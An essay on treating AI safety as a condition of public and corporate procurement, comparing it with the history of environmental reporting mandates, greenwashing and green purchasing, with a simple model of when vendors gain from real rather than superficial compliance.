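# AI Safety as a Procurement Requirement: Lessons from Environmental Reporting

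## What would it mean to make AI safety a condition of purchase?

Procurement is how a government or company chooses suppliers and sets the terms on which it buys. Public procurement accounts for around 15% of the European Union's gross domestic product, according to The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*. Spending of that size gives buyers some influence over how suppliers behave, and many have used it to ask about more than price, most visibly about a supplier's environmental record. Companies at first reported on that record voluntarily, but customers and investors came to expect the reports, and legislators later required many of them.

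Governments and companies that buy AI have begun to ask vendors about safety in much the same way. When buyers asked about environmental performance, some suppliers changed what they made and how they made it, while others engaged in greenwashing, which means making their environmental performance look better than it was. AI vendors may likewise make their systems safer, or they may comply superficially, meeting the letter of a requirement without changing the conduct or the product that the buyer wanted to change.

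### Where a requirement can sit

A buyer can write safety into a purchase when it decides who may bid, when it compares the bids, and when it drafts the contract.

A US federal agency must find a contractor "responsible" before awarding it a contract. Manuel (2014), in *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, explained that responsibility describes the contractor, while price and qualifications belong to the bid. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.104-1 General standards* (2026), a responsible contractor has adequate funds, a satisfactory record of performance, integrity and business ethics, and the organisation and controls to do the work, including quality assurance and safety programmes where appropriate. An agency buying an AI system could perhaps read that last item as covering a developer's testing practices, though the wording is better suited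 to a factory.

The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) sets equivalent rules for public buyers in member states. Buyers must exclude a company with a final conviction for offences such as fraud or corruption. They may also exclude a company for grave professional misconduct, serious misrepresentation in the tender, or significant or persistent failures under an earlier public contract that led to termination, damages or a similar sanction. These optional exclusions last at most three years from the event. A company can end its exclusion sooner by showing that it has paid for the damage, cooperated with investigators and changed its organisation to prevent a repeat.

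A baseline requirement is a condition that every bidder must meet. It can apply to the product as well as the vendor, since a tender that fails the buyer's stated specifications is rejected however low its price. A baseline is the strongest incentive a buyer has because vendors that miss it lose the whole contract. But vendors gain nothing by exceeding it, and a buyer who sets it above what most vendors can reach may end up with one bidder, or none.

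After excluding ineligible bidders, the buyer scores the rest. The law firm Sheppard Mullin notes that US statutes direct agencies to choose the responsible source with the most advantageous proposal, considering only price or cost and the other factors in the solicitation. An agency therefore cannot give credit for safety if it left safety out of the solicitation. European buyers must normally publish the weight of each criterion, link each one to the subject matter of the contract, and write specifications that let them verify bidders' claims. The criteria can cover how a supplier makes the product, even if the process can't be detected in the finished product. A European buyer could plausibly score how a developer tested the model on offer, but a promise about the developer's general conduct would be harder to link to the contract.

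When buyers score safety with points, vendors can make up for a poor safety score with a lower price. Suppose safety is worth 10 points out of 100 and price is worth 50. A vendor that has done nothing on safety loses at most 10 points, and it can win them back by charging less, which is easier because it has spent nothing on safety.

Buyers can also write safety requirements into the contract itself. Article 70 of the European directive, in the part headed *Rules on Public Contracts* (2020), lets buyers set special conditions for how the supplier performs the work, including environmental and social ones, provided that they announce the conditions in advance and link them to the subject matter of the contract. These conditions bind only the winning bidder, but they last as long as the contract, which matters when the vendor keeps updating the software. A clause can give the buyer the right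 to retest the system, receive incident reports, or end the contract. If the vendor only resells the underlying model, a flow-down clause, which a supplier must also impose on its own subcontractors, can extend the requirements to the company that built it. A serious breach can also count against the vendor in its next tender, because American and European buyers both consider past performance when they judge eligibility.

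Both rulebooks are changing. The law firm Schwabe, in *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, calls the current rewrite of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation the most significant in its forty-year history. On September 9, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's three core procurement directives with one directly applicable regulation, as Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026) reports. Details such as exclusion periods may therefore change. A private company has more freedom than a public buyer, but it still has to decide whether to make safety a condition for bidding, a scoring criterion or a contractual duty.

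### What "safety" covers

"Safety" has at least five meanings for someone buying an AI system, and a requirement may cover one and miss the others. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) lists reliability, safety and fairness as separate qualities that the complexity of AI systems hides from users. A buyer needs finer distinctions than these.

| Meaning | What can go wrong | A check that could miss it |
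|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system gives wrong answers in ordinary use | A benchmark score on data unlike the buyer's own |
| Security | An attacker steals data or manipulates the system | An accuracy test |
| Bias | Errors fall more heavily on some groups of people | An average error rate |
| Misuse | A user gets help with a crime or an attack | A trial with well-meaning staff |
| Loss of control | The system acts outside its instructions, and people cannot readily stop it | A short test in which the system has no means to act |

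*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) primer on checking products against standards, uses a coffee pot to show how a standard can fail to meet a buyer's objective. If the buyer wants confidence that the pot is electrically safe, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough. An AI product with a good bias test and no misuse test has a similar gap. The vendor need not be dishonest, since the buyer may have asked for "safety" without specifying which risks to test.

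The five meanings also differ in who gets hurt. An unreliable or insecure system usually harms the buyer, who then has a reason to pay for something better. Misuse and loss of control can harm people outside the sale, so a self-interested buyer will tend to ask too little about those risks. Public buyers have more reason to ask because they are responsible for the wider public.

How a buyer words the requirement also matters. Carnahan and Phelps contrast two kinds of standard for a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a way to test it, while a design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave the manufacturer free to find a better design. For AI, "the system must refuse these kinds of request in this test" is a performance requirement, and "the developer must have a safety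 team" is closer to a design requirement. The design requirement is much easier to satisfy on paper, but it is also easier to write, because there is no settled test for loss of control.

### What a vendor can offer as proof

NIST sorts checks by whether the supplier (first party), the buyer (second party) or an independent body (third party) carries them out. A vendor's evidence can take four forms along that range.

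The cheapest kind of evidence a buyer can ask for is an attestation, the vendor's own signed statement that it meets a requirement. Standards bodies use the word for any statement of conformity and call the vendor's version a supplier's declaration. In the early stages of European tenders, buyers must accept a standard self-declaration as preliminary evidence, and they normally have to collect the supporting documents only from the bidder they intend to choose. Anyone can sign such a form, so its value as evidence depends almost entirely on the consequences for signatories who lie.

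Certification is a statement by an outside body that a vendor or product meets a published standard. According to the Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, a supplier may test and inspect its own product and declare that it meets the standard, but may not certify it. Another body can accredit the certifier, which means vouching for its competence. Under the European Union's directive, buyers may demand certificates or test reports from accredited bodies, but they must accept equivalents. If a vendor could not get a certificate in time through no fault of its own, buyers must also accept other adequate proof, such as a manufacturer's technical file.

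Certificates have two weaknesses for a buyer of AI. First, some cover a company's management procedures, and a company with orderly procedures can still sell a bad model. Second, where an EU member state runs an official certification scheme for suppliers, European law requires buyers to presume that a certified supplier is suitable, and they may not question what the certificate covers without justification. A weak certificate from such a scheme could therefore leave a buyer worse off than no certificate.

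An audit is an examination of evidence by someone other than the people responsible for the work. Audits vary widely in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) grades outside reviews of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the shallowest reviews, reviewers query the model from outside for a few weeks and report, for example, that they found no evidence in that time that it could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. In the deepest, several independently selected teams have full access to the company, inspect its premises at short notice, interview its staff and verify its hardware. Some other industries would not call the shallowest reviews audits, but *Frontier AI Auditing* counts them as meaningful evidence compared with self-assessment alone. That seems right as long as the buyer does not read more into the conclusion than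 the reviewers wrote.

Finally, the buyer can run tests. US agencies have growing room to do so. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) notes that the rewritten rules for negotiated contracts let them treat a demonstration as an evaluation factor in its own right. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) suggests that buyers ask for records instead of descriptions. A buyer would request a sample of real output records and have an independent verifier check them. It would then ask the vendor to restore the evidence behind an output produced before the system's latest update. This last request matters because most audits take place after an update, and many vendors could describe their record-keeping well but fail it.

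A buyer's own tests work best for reliability and bias, because the buyer knows its own cases and can see the errors, but they work poorly for rare and dangerous behaviour. A city government can check whether a system answers housing questions correctly, but it lacks the staff and access to test whether the underlying model would help design a weapon, so it has to rely on someone with more access.

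### Why unchecked claims turn empty

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that quality can fall in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, the bad ones being called "lemons" in American English. Since buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, both sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. Average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

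In Akerlof's example, car quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price p within that range, owners offer only cars of quality p or less, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers will pay one and a half times that, or three quarters of p, which is less than the price. No car sells at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the legitimate business it drives out. An AI vendor that has spent heavily on safety is in the same position as the owner of a good car if its competitors can make the same claims at no cost.

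Sellers of good products can prove their quality, and in simple models nearly all of them do. Erlei and colleagues note that real sellers disclose selectively, and they tested how this affects people choosing among AI systems. Their 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and earned money for correct answers. For each of 30 decisions, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. One third of the lemons still had a high accuracy score, as a system might if it did well on a benchmark but badly in actual use.

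Showing people the accuracy scores helped them enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. The benefit shrank when nine of the ten systems were lemons, partly because a high score became a less reliable sign of a good system, even though the test hadn't changed. With three lemons in the pool, seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good, but with nine lemons, only one in four was. If careless vendors can also earn a safety label, the label will lose value in the same way as more of them enter the market.

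Even when participants could see exactly which systems were good, they delegated only about 58% of decisions and gave up around 20% of what they could have earned. The participants were members of the public playing for small sums, and the experiment measured accuracy and data quality, not protection against misuse or loss of control. Professional buyers may be better at reading labels, but they will also face vendors who actively shape those labels, which the simulated sellers did not do.

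Companies were making misleading environmental claims before the word "greenwashing" existed. In 1971 the Council on Economic Priorities found that much corporate advertising on environmental themes was irrelevant or even deceptive, and that a large share came from the worst polluters, according to a report reprinted in Science News' *50 years ago, corporate greenwashing was well under way* (2021). The word plays on "whitewashing", and people often credit it to the environmentalist Jay Westerveld, who reportedly used it in a 1986 essay about hotels that urged guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. In his newspaper column *'Greenwashing'*, Zimmer (2022) traced it to a Colorado newspaper in 1983, so several people probably came up with it independently. The towel signs may well have saved some water, but they gave a misleading picture of the hotels' priorities.

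"Safetywashing" means giving a misleadingly favourable picture of how safe an AI system or its developer is. Some people in AI ethics recall hearing the word in 2018. In 2022, writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing. Early on, critics applied it to a start-up that trained models to operate other companies' software and presented this as the safest route to general intelligence. They also had in mind companies that publicise a safety team with little power, or that say "safety" when they mean inoffensive output.

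### When does real compliance pay?

A small model shows how much checking it takes to make safetywashing a bad bet. It is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose a contract is worth B to a vendor before the cost of meeting the safety requirement. Real compliance costs C. Superficial compliance costs s, which is much less. The buyer detects superficial compliance with probability p, and the vendor then loses the contract and pays a penalty F. A vendor that really complies earns B − C. A vendor that complies on paper earns (1 − p)B − pF − s on average. Real compliance therefore pays when

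C − s < p(B + F)

The left side is the money saved by faking, and the right side is the expected loss from getting caught. Suppose B = $10 million, C = $2 million and s = $0.1 million. With no penalty beyond losing the contract, p must exceed 1.9/10, or 19%. With an additional penalty of $10 million, p must exceed 1.9/20, or 9.5%. If the buyer catches one faker in ten, a vendor facing no additional penalty expects $8.9 million from faking and $8 million from complying. The penalty reduces the expected gain from faking to $7.9 million, slightly less than the gain from complying.

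| Case (C = $2m, s = $0.1m) | B | F | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract, no penalty | $10m | 0 | 19% |
| One contract, penalty | $10m | $10m | 9.5% |
| One small contract, no penalty | $2.5m | 0 | 76% |
| Five buyers with one shared requirement, no penalty | $50m | 0 | 3.8% |

The last two rows suggest that a small buyer acting alone is unlikely to change a vendor's conduct, because making a model safer costs about the same whoever asks for it. If five buyers accept the same evidence, and all drop a vendor that any one of them catches, they need very little detection. B is the contract's value to the vendor, not its price. If a $10 million contract yields only $2 million before compliance costs, the threshold with no penalty rises to 95%, and a vendor that really complies earns nothing.

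The model leaves out reputation and the buyer's dependence on the vendor, among other things. Other customers may leave a vendor after a public failure, which acts as an extra penalty, but only if they hear of the failure and have another vendor to switch to. A buyer that depends on one vendor may never impose the penalty F, and the vendor will know this.

The buyer must catch a larger share of fakers if it also fails some compliant vendors by mistake. Suppose it wrongly fails a compliant vendor with probability q and punishes it as it would a faker. Real compliance is then more profitable than faking when C − s < (p − q)(B + F). With the $10 million penalty and a false alarm rate of 5%, the buyer must catch more than 14.5% of fakers instead of 9.5%. If p and q are equal, the test cannot tell compliant vendors from fakers, and no penalty is large enough to make compliance the more profitable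 choice.

The model's most serious omission is that C pays for whatever the requirement measures, which may not be safety. A coffee-pot maker could spend the full C on the cord, face an inspector who catches every bad cord, and still sell a pot with a dangerous heating element.

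## How did environmental reporting become expected, and then required?

Most environmental reporting laws require companies to measure and publish their pollution, but not to reduce it. Their history therefore shows what companies do when they only have to report. According to *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), companies first published climate reports voluntarily, outsiders then collected and compared them, a common framework followed, and reporting later became mandatory. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot*, counts more than 25 years from the initial framework for corporate sustainability to mandatory standards.

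That account fits large listed companies and their climate reports reasonably well. But the first important reporting law predates all the voluntary frameworks, and since 2025 governments on both sides of the Atlantic have been withdrawing requirements.

### A disaster and a law

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. Eight months later a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Americans who lived near chemical plants had no easy way to find out what those plants stored or released, and in 1986 Congress passed a "right-to-know" law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. The law required manufacturers to report each plant's annual releases of some 300 individual chemicals and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)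 to publish the figures, but it did not limit the releases.

Some companies reacted before the EPA published the data. In mid-1988, as the first reports fell due, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions 90% by the end of 1992. When the EPA published the figures in 1989, newspapers used them to name the largest local polluters. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out.

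Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. It is hard to say how much of this decline the inventory caused. Companies mostly estimated their releases instead of measuring them, so a new calculation method could lower the reported total without any change in actual releases. Congress also tightened the law on air pollution in 1990. Still, the inventory gave campaigners, journalists and investors a reason to think that publicity alone could get companies to change their behavior.

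### How investors came to expect reports

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. That September Ceres, a new coalition of investors and environmental groups, published ten principles for corporate conduct. Signatories promised, among other things, to audit their environmental performance every year and publish the results. This went well beyond the Toxics Release Inventory, which covered chemical releases from American factories. Ceres had no legal power, but its members owned shares and could put resolutions to a vote at annual meetings. Few large companies signed in the early years. The first Fortune 500 company to sign was the oil refiner Sun Company, in 1993.

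More companies published environmental reports during the 1990s, each in whatever form suited it, while investors and campaigners sent them overlapping questionnaires. Ceres and the Tellus Institute, a research group in Boston, founded the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) in 1997 to create a single format. The GRI issued its first guidelines in 2000. Dhanorkar credits the GRI and a later American body, the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, with the common metrics that let investors compare companies and spot laggards. He may be a little generous, since companies could choose how much of the GRI's guidelines to follow. He also cites a 2023 United Nations report that found many fast-fashion companies were still making "vague and inflated" claims.

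A common format did not help if a company declined to report. CDP, a British non-profit founded as the Carbon Disclosure Project, addressed this by requesting the information on behalf of shareholders. In 2002 it sent its first questionnaire to the world's 500 largest listed companies in the name of 35 institutional investors, who together managed about $4.5 trillion. Executives could ignore a campaign group more easily than their own shareholders, and CDP also published the names of companies that did not answer. It later sent similar questionnaires to suppliers on behalf of their large customers.

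CDP asked about greenhouse gases, and most companies answered using categories from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard from 2001. Governments later wrote the same categories into law. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines them:

- Scope 1 covers emissions from sources that the company owns or controls.
- Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys.
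- Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, from its suppliers at one end to the use of its products at the other.

Scope 3 emissions are usually by far the largest of the three categories. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites a CDP estimate that these emissions average 11.4 times Scopes 1 and 2 combined.

By the early 2010s, large companies were expected to report, but investors did not fully trust what they received. CDP's questionnaire had no binding reporting standard, and nobody had to verify the answers. In a 2009 survey, British fund managers named both gaps as important barriers to using voluntary emissions data (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021, *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*). These gaps gave investors who had asked for voluntary reports a reason to want a law.

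Central bankers had a different reason for wanting disclosure. In 2015 Mark Carney warned that climate change could cause sudden losses across the financial system. He led both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. The board set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). In 2017 the task force recommended that companies explain how they governed climate risk, how it affected their strategy, how they managed it, and which metrics and targets they used.

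Earlier frameworks had mostly covered companies' effects on the environment, but the task force asked companies to report how climate change might affect them. This was much closer to what financial regulators already required companies to tell investors, so a regulator could adopt the recommendations without claiming any new responsibility for the environment. Saeri and colleagues add that the reports that followed gave regulators a shared vocabulary and a framework they could standardise.

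The IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, built on this work by creating the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in 2021. The board issued its first two standards in 2023. The ISSB is a private body, and its standards bind companies only where a government adopts them, although Saeri and colleagues call them mandatory. By mid-2025, 36 jurisdictions had adopted the standards or were taking steps to do so.

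### The mandates

The Climate Change Act of 2008 gave British ministers until April 2012 either to require emissions reporting or to explain why they had not. The resulting regulations came into force in October 2013. They require listed companies incorporated in the UK to include in their annual reports their total Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions and a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales. Companies may choose their method of calculation as long as it is what the government calls "robust and accepted". The board must approve the report, and directors who are reckless about compliance face fines.

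The European Union's 2014 directive on non-financial reporting covered listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, beginning with financial year 2017. Companies could choose their own reporting framework, and auditors only had to check that a statement existed. The European Commission later concluded that the reports were hard to compare and left out information that investors needed. By then the EU had begun to require fund managers to disclose how sustainable their investments were, which they could not do without data from the companies they invested in.

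The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 was meant to fix this. It introduced detailed common standards and outside checks on the reports. Companies had to report their effects on the world as well as the world's effects on them. Dhanorkar puts the directive's reach at over 50,000 companies, a figure that applies to the directive as first adopted.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, proposed a climate disclosure rule in 2022 and adopted a weaker one in March 2024. While the SEC was deliberating, California became the first state to require such disclosures, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2023 (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions,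 including Scope 3 emissions from 2027. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years.

| Year | Step | Legal force when introduced | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | US Toxics Release Inventory | Law | Manufacturing plants that use listed chemicals |
| 1989 | Ceres principles | Voluntary | Companies that sign |
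| 1995 | Danish green accounts | Law | The most polluting plants |
| 2000 | GRI guidelines | Voluntary | Any organisation |
| 2002 | First CDP questionnaire | Voluntary | The 500 largest listed companies |
| 2010 | French emissions reports | Law | Organisations with more than 500 employees |
| 2013 | UK emissions rule | Law | Listed companies incorporated in the UK |
| 2014 | EU non-financial reporting directive | Law | Large listed companies, banks and insurers |
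| 2017 | TCFD recommendations | Voluntary | Companies that raise money from investors |
| 2022 | EU sustainability reporting directive | Law | Over 50,000 companies |
| 2023 | ISSB standards | Voluntary unless a government adopts them | Companies in adopting jurisdictions |
| 2023 | California's SB 253 and SB 261 | Law | Large companies that do business in the state |
| 2024 | SEC climate rule | Law, suspended within a month | Virtually all US public companies |

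Laws and voluntary schemes alternate in this table, and sometimes a law made the voluntary scheme possible. In 1991 the EPA used the Toxics Release Inventory to identify the largest emitters of 17 chemicals and invited them to cut those releases by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA needed these compulsory reports to know whom to invite and to check the results. European factories and power stations had also been reporting emissions by law since 2005, under the EU's carbon trading system, while their parent companies were still deciding how to respond to CDP.

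### Did the mandates change what companies did?

The British rule offers the best evidence, because emissions data from the trading system exist for the years before and after it. Downar and colleagues traced each plant in the system to its ultimate owner and added up each company's emissions from 2009 to 2018. Accredited outside verifiers checked the figures in the same way throughout, so companies' reporting choices could not produce a false improvement.

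They compared 24 companies subject to the rule with 104 listed companies from other western European countries. Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other. If British emissions had fallen by 10% and the others by 2%, the estimated effect would be about 8%. The researchers adjusted for company size, debt, national economic growth and industry trends, among other things. They left out plants that had closed or nearly closed. They also left out electricity producers, because Britain had imposed an extra carbon charge on them in 2013.

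After the rule took effect, the British companies' direct emissions fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. The study's main estimates range from roughly 7% to 9%, depending on whether the researchers analysed plants or whole companies and which adjustments they made. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, so the companies did not cut emissions only by producing less. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

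Before the rule, readers could work out each company's direct emissions from the public register of plants, and more than two thirds of the British companies took part in CDP. The rule put a single total in the annual report, under the board's name. Downar and colleagues call this a "pillory" effect. Dhanorkar argues that companies routinely ignored reputational pressure when profits were at stake, and changed once regulations created legal liability. The British result only partly supports this argument, because directors could be fined over the report but the rule imposed no penalty for the emissions themselves.

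The 8% figure is somewhat uncertain. It comes from only 24 companies, and because all of them are British, it could reflect anything else that affected British manufacturers after 2013. The broader environmental reporting introduced by the same regulations may also have contributed to the fall. An earlier version of the study, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues' *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (2020), put the fall at 14–18% and found a 9% rise in production costs. Estimates that change this much between drafts depend heavily on the choice of sample and method.

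The study's data cover direct emissions from European plants, so a company that shut its own generator and bought power from the grid would appear to have improved. The study also could not rule out a shift to plants outside Europe. In addition, the trading system caps total emissions, so a company that emits less can sell its spare allowances to one that wants to emit more. The study is therefore good evidence that reporting changed what these companies did, but weaker evidence that it reduced Europe's emissions by the same amount.

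Other studies mostly found effects in the same direction. Downar and colleagues describe one by Grewal, which found that among companies already reporting to CDP, those subject to the British rule later reported larger emissions cuts. The difference was greater among companies with high initial emissions, though her figures were the companies' own. They also describe a study by Christensen and colleagues of American mines, whose operators already had to send accident and citation records to a public regulator. After Congress made listed companies repeat those records in their financial reports, safety in those companies' mines improved.

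Some researchers have found little effect. In *Different Rays of Sunlight*, Matisoff (2013) compared American plants covered by state carbon reporting laws with similar plants that were not, and did the same for companies that answered CDP. He found no effect from either kind of programme on emissions or on emissions relative to output. The state schemes collected data but did little to show it to investors or the public, which may be why they performed worse than the British rule.

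Reporting can also move pollution to places the report does not cover. Since 2010 large American plants have had to report greenhouse gases to the EPA. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that power plants subject to this rule cut their emission rates by 7%, but companies that also owned plants below the reporting threshold shifted some emissions to those plants. Checking the reported figures would not have caught this superficial compliance, because the figures were accurate.

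### The retreat

Europe's cuts began with a worry about competitiveness. In a September 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, named sustainability reporting as a major regulatory burden. The Commission proposed an "Omnibus" package of amendments in February 2025, and the EU soon postponed the reporting duty for companies that had not yet started. The final version, which the Council of the EU approved in February 2026, limits the 2022 directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The Commission's proposal would have exempted about 80% of the companies originally covered, and the final thresholds exempt more.

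The Omnibus also drops plans for stricter assurance of the reports and for industry-specific standards. Smaller suppliers gain a right to withhold some of the information that large customers request for their own sustainability reports. The directive still applies to the largest companies, though, and Dechert's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that it may still apply to American companies regardless of U.S. federal action.

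The American federal rule on climate disclosure never took effect. The SEC adopted it by three votes to two on March 6, 2024, and suspended it on April 4 after opponents sued. In March 2025, under new leadership, the commission voted to stop defending the rule. The court then put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence. On May 29, 2026, the SEC proposed to withdraw the rule entirely. Its *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) calls the rule a "dramatic overreach" of the commission's authority. Public comments closed on August 3, and the SEC had not announced a final decision by early December. *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that public pension managers were among those who asked the SEC to keep the rule. They said it would provide valuable information that they could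 not always get otherwise.

California's laws have partly survived a challenge from business groups, which argue that the state is compelling companies to speak. On November 9, 2026, a federal appeals court allowed Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting to continue but found that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment. The first emissions reports were due the next day, under a regulation that had taken effect only on October 12, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026).

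The judges distinguished facts from opinions. Figures for emissions from a company's own operations are factual and useful to investors, so the state needed only a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the rule. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court accepted studies showing that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduces emissions by about 7% to 8%. California had no comparable evidence for Scope 3, which depends on suppliers' data or industry averages. The court objected more strongly to SB 261 because it requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

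An AI developer's count of serious incidents resembles a Scope 1 figure in this respect, while its assessment of the risk of losing control of a model looks more like an SB 261 report. A US state that required every developer to publish such an assessment might face a similar challenge. A buyer that asks for one in its own contract is in a different legal position.

The ruling is preliminary. A lower court must decide whether the emissions law can stand without its Scope 3 provision. If it cannot, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could fall too. The losing side can also ask for a rehearing or ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

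Political support for voluntary reporting has weakened too. Dhanorkar counts more than 150 bills in American states by 2023 to discourage companies from adopting environmental, social and governance policies, and notes that large financial firms such as BlackRock and JP Morgan have retreated from earlier climate commitments. Attanayake (2026) reports in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* that the SEC is also moving to make it harder for shareholders to press companies on climate. Shareholder proposals are not legally binding, but they were among the few tools Ceres had in 1989. If the SEC completes both changes, American investors will lose the federal rule and part of the means they used to get reports before the rule existed.

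## Did green purchasing change what suppliers did?

A reporting law applies to a company whoever its customers are, but a buyer can press an environmental demand more directly by giving the order to another supplier. Governments and large companies have made such demands since the early 1990s, mostly through product labels, management certificates and questionnaires. Suppliers often did literally what these buyers asked, but this did not always reduce pollution.

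### Labels, certificates and questionnaires

Governments have relied mainly on labels. The EPA launched Energy Star in 1992 as a voluntary label for efficient computers and monitors, and in 1993 a presidential order required federal agencies to buy computers that qualified. The label later spread to more than 60 product categories. Under a 2005 law, agencies must buy products that carry the label or that the Department of Energy has designated as efficient, unless an exemption applies. EPEAT, a register of electronics that opened in 2006, covers materials, repair and recycling as well as energy. A 2007 order required agencies to meet at least 95% of their electronics needs with EPEAT-registered products where an EPEAT standard existed. Manufacturers declared which criteria each product met, and reviewers checked a sample afterwards.

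Large manufacturers were more likely to ask about the supplier than about the product. In 1999 Ford and General Motors gave their suppliers a few years to adopt ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's environmental effects that the International Organization for Standardization published in 1996. Under the standard, a company lists those effects, sets goals, trains staff, measures its progress and audits itself, and an outside body can then certify that it does all this. The standard contains no pollution limits, so a company can set modest goals, meet them and keep its certificate.

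Questionnaires, such as those CDP sends to suppliers on behalf of their customers, require less. EcoVadis, a French company founded in 2007, scores suppliers from 0 to 100, mostly on documents they upload. A supplier can share the same answers or score with many customers, which saves both sides work, but the analysts who review the documents may never see the factory.

### Effects on private markets

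The best evidence that public buying can change a private market comes from buildings. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to be green but required nothing of private developers. Most of these policies specified LEED, which certifies projects by awarding points for design features and environmental targets. The paper matched 26 cities that had adopted a policy by 2008 with 180 that had not, using population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a proxy for green tastes.

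Each year that a city had a green purchasing policy was associated with 2.1 more private LEED registrations than in the matched cities, or about 30% of the average city's total for the whole eight-year period. Neighbouring cities with no policy of their own had a 12% increase on the same basis, so favourable treatment by the adopting city's planning office can't be the whole explanation. More architects and contractors also qualified as LEED professionals. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that developers had been waiting for suppliers who knew the standard, suppliers had been waiting for clients, and public orders broke the deadlock. The effect was no larger in greener cities, although it should have been if the policies had worked mainly by making people aware of LEED.

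The result is less certain than the 30% figure suggests. When the researchers compared cities before and after adoption, the effect was positive but no longer statistically significant in the adopting cities, though it was significant in neighbouring ones. They also counted registrations, which declare an intention to certify, and did not measure energy use. A developer can earn LEED points for something as cheap as a bike rack. Simcoe and Toffel cite an engineering study of 121 certified projects that used 25–30% less energy than comparable buildings, but the owners volunteered their data, and those with wasteful buildings were probably less willing to do so.

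Refrigerators provide more direct evidence about products. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, plotted the efficiency of models on the American market from 2003 to 2010. Most either just met the legal minimum or sat exactly at the Energy Star threshold, and few exceeded the threshold. It rose from 10% better than the minimum to 15% in 2004 and 20% in 2008. Each time, manufacturers introduced models that met the new level and dropped those that no longer qualified, although the EPA usually gave only a year's notice. Households buy most refrigerators, so this is evidence about the label as a whole, not government orders alone.

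An AI buyer who sets a pass mark on a safety test should expect vendors to gather just above it in the same way, and will have to raise the mark as products improve. Under a 2009 agreement, the EPA and the Department of Energy review Energy Star thresholds for home appliances at least every three years, or when about 35% of sales qualify, and update those for fast-changing office equipment about every two years. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, shows why they needed such a rule. More than 87% of standard dishwasher models would have met a threshold due to take effect in 2011, and the EPA replaced it with one that it expected 21% to meet.

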